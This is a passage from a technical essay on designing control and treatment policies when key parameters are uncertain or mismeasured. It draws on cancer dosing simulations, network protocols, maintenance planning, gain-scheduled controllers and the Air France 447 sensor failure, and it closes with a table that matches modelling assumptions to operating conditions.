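In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) compute blind policies for simulated patients with advanced prostate cancer. The drug abiraterone suppresses cancer cells that are sensitive to it. These cells compete with resistant ones, so continuous treatment eventually leaves the resistant cells free to grow. Pausing the drug in time lets enough sensitive cells survive to hold the resistant ones back. The best time to pause depends on how many cells of each type the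 patient started with. The doctor can't observe this, and only measures PSA, a blood marker of the tumour's total size, once a month.

An existing rule, AT50, pauses treatment when PSA falls below half its starting level and resumes it when PSA returns to the starting level. Xie and colleagues trained policies that use the whole history of readings and treatments. The table shows the average number of months before the cancer progressed, up to a maximum of 65.

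| Policy | Exact PSA | PSA wrong by up to about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| AT50 | 29.6 | 16.5 |
| Learned from exact readings | 50.4 | 33.0 |
| Learned from inaccurate readings | 45.9 | 44.5 |

Errors of this size are realistic for PSA tests, and they remove almost all of AT50's advantage over continuous treatment. Training with errors loses 4.4 months if the readings are exact and gains 11.5 months if they have errors of this size, so it is better on average when the chance of such errors is above about 28%.

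The model of the disease could also be wrong. Another policy trained against an adversary that changed how fast the tumour grew and how strongly its cells competed. When the original model was correct, this policy achieved about two months less than the one trained only on that model. In the harshest test, where the adversary chose these values every month, the adversarially trained policy achieved 25.1 months, compared with 17.5 for the other.

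### Channels and wear

The network protocol of Badings and colleagues also starts without the value of an important parameter, the share of packets that its channel loses. But a sender can estimate this share quickly, and a lost packet usually does little harm because the sender can transmit it again. Raskin and Sankur's formula shows that 410 packets are enough to tell a 5% loss rate from a 20% one with 99% reliability. A sender that transmits 1,000 packets a second collects that many in under half a second, whereas the cancer patient provides at most 65 PSA readings in five years. A blind policy with memory therefore suits the network well, as long as the loss rate doesn't change too quickly.

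A controller can also treat an estimate of channel quality as a measurement. *Switching LPV Approach for Analysis and Control of TCP-based Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes a controller that operates over an internet connection and adjusts its gains using parameters that the sender measures or estimates, partly from dropped packets. The design also accounts for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic.

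The parameters that govern wear take much longer to infer. Arcieri, Hoelzl and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging POMDPs and Bayesian decision making for robust maintenance planning*, plan maintenance for Swiss railway track. Special trains measure the track's shape, which imperfectly indicates the condition of the ground layers beneath it. The researchers use these records to estimate how likely each possible set of deterioration and repair probabilities is, then look for a policy that does best on average over all the plausible sets, so the maintenance team doesn't have to know the true one.

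*Robust Remanufacturing Planning with Parameter Uncertainty* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) instead protects against the worst case. At each inspection, the operator of a machine part can keep using it, restore it to a like-new condition or scrap it. Each restoration makes the part wear faster afterwards, and the operator has only limited data to estimate how much faster. The researchers treat the uncertainty in each state as independent and compute a policy for the worst plausible wear. In tests on simulated data from NASA jet engines, this policy consistently had better worst-case performance than one that treated the estimates as exact.

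The choice between these two goals depends partly on whether each section of track has its own wear rates. If it does, unexpectedly durable sections can make up for fragile ones, and the average is a sensible goal. If one unknown set of rates applies to the whole network, a bad set affects every section at once, so the operator has more reason to plan for the worst case.

The worst-case method also leaves out some risks, because the sets of plausible probabilities that Zhu and colleagues use never include an outcome that is absent from the data. If no engine in the records has gone straight from good condition to failure, the policy is computed as if that were impossible. More caution within the set can't correct this, so the engineer has to add such outcomes by hand.

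### Combining the two assumptions

An engineer can treat different parts of θ differently. *Variable-Pitch Power Regulation of Tethered-Wing Systems Based on Robust Gain-Scheduling H-infinity Control* (2022) describes two controller designs for a tethered wing that generates power. The operating conditions depend on the tether length, the angle at which the wing meets the air and one other variable. Measurements of the angle may be inaccurate, so one design schedules its gains on the tether length alone and treats the other two variables as uncertain. The second design schedules on all three but leaves a margin for errors in the doubtful measurements.

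A controller can also rely on a reading more at some moments than at others. *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* (2023) simulates an app that sends people prompts to exercise and has to guess their current situation. In some tests the guess was wrong up to about 40% of the time. When the policy received the probability of each situation instead of a single guess, it learned, without a programmed threshold, to tailor its prompts mostly when the situation was fairly certain.

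Safety-critical systems often use a parameter reading while it passes certain checks and switch to a simpler controller when it fails them. That controller could be one that doesn't need the reading, such as the design in *Data-Driven Min-Max MPC for LPV Systems with Unknown Scheduling Signal* (2024), which stabilises a plant without measuring the scheduling variable as long as the variable stays within a known bound.

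### Air France 447

The Airbus A330 has a switch of this kind. Its flight control computers compare three independently measured airspeeds and normally use the middle one. If one differs too much from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, the computers reject them as well and change from "normal law" to "alternate 2 law". They also make this change if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. Under normal law, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Under alternate 2 law, the aircraft only warns of a stall, so the pilots must prevent it themselves, and sideways movements of the stick control the wing surfaces directly.

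On 1 June 2009, ice crystals very probably blocked the speed probes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. Two of the three measured speeds dropped within two seconds, and the third dropped soon after. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to alternate 2 law for the rest of the flight. The control surfaces responded correctly to the pilots' commands, but the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and stalled within a minute. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea about four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. In a simulation of the first 54 seconds without pilot input, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left but its altitude changed little.

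Voting among sensors works only if most of them are right, and three sensors of similar design can fail together in the same ice. In the accident, the A330's computers detected the disagreement, and the switch to the fallback worked. The failure came in the next stage, which relied on two surprised pilots. Neither copilot had trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude, and the warning display showed no clear message that the speeds disagreed. An engineer who certifies such a system also has to test how the person or program that takes over handles faulty readings.

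The fallback also has to work from wherever the switch may happen. A blind policy certified for flights starting at the launch site may be useless if the drone detects halfway along route A that the wind reading was false. The drone can no longer choose randomly between the routes, so it needs another option, such as a place to land.

Safeguards shouldn't depend on the reading that has failed. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the A330's computers ignore the sensors that trigger the stall warning, so the warning stopped several times while the aircraft was still stalled. The cancer simulation has a similar weakness. Its safety rule requires treatment whenever PSA is at or above its starting level, but the rule uses the same inaccurate test as the policy. A tumour that has grown by 20%, which counts as progression, can still give a reading below the starting level, so treatment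 may resume too late.

Finally, the controller must not switch back too soon or too often. On flight 447, the bars that show pilots where to steer disappeared several times and returned when the measured speeds agreed again. At one point they returned in a mode set to a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, which may have made the pilot's nose-up commands look right.

Frequent switching can destabilise a system even when both controllers are stable. Suppose that under either controller a disturbance never exceeds c·e^(−λt) times its original size. If the controller waits at least T seconds between switches, disturbances are sure to shrink from one switch to the next when

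T > ln(c)/λ.

With c = 10 and λ = 1 per second, a wait of just over 2.3 seconds is enough. *Dwell-Time Based Stability Analysis and L2 Control of LPV Systems* (2020) applies the same idea to parameters that jump and then stay constant for a minimum time. Its controller adjusts its gains gradually after each jump instead of all at once.

### Matching the assumption to the conditions

Several rows of this table may apply to the same system.

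| Conditions | Suitable assumption |
|---|---|
| A reliable θ arrives before any irreversible action, with time to compute | Parameter-observing |
| As above, but there is no time to compute or someone must approve the rule in advance | Parameter-observing, with a prepared map from θ to policies |
| θ arrives partway through the run | Blind at first, then parameter-observing |
| No reading, but evidence comes quickly and mistakes are cheap | Blind, with memory |
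| No reading, and evidence comes too late or θ changes too fast | Blind, with one policy chosen for its average or worst case |
| Readings contain random errors of a known size | A policy designed for and tested with those errors |
| Some parts of θ are reliable and others aren't | Observe the reliable parts and treat the rest as uncertain |
| An attacker may control a minority of the sensors | Vote among sensors, with a blind fallback |
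| An attacker may control every source of θ | Blind |
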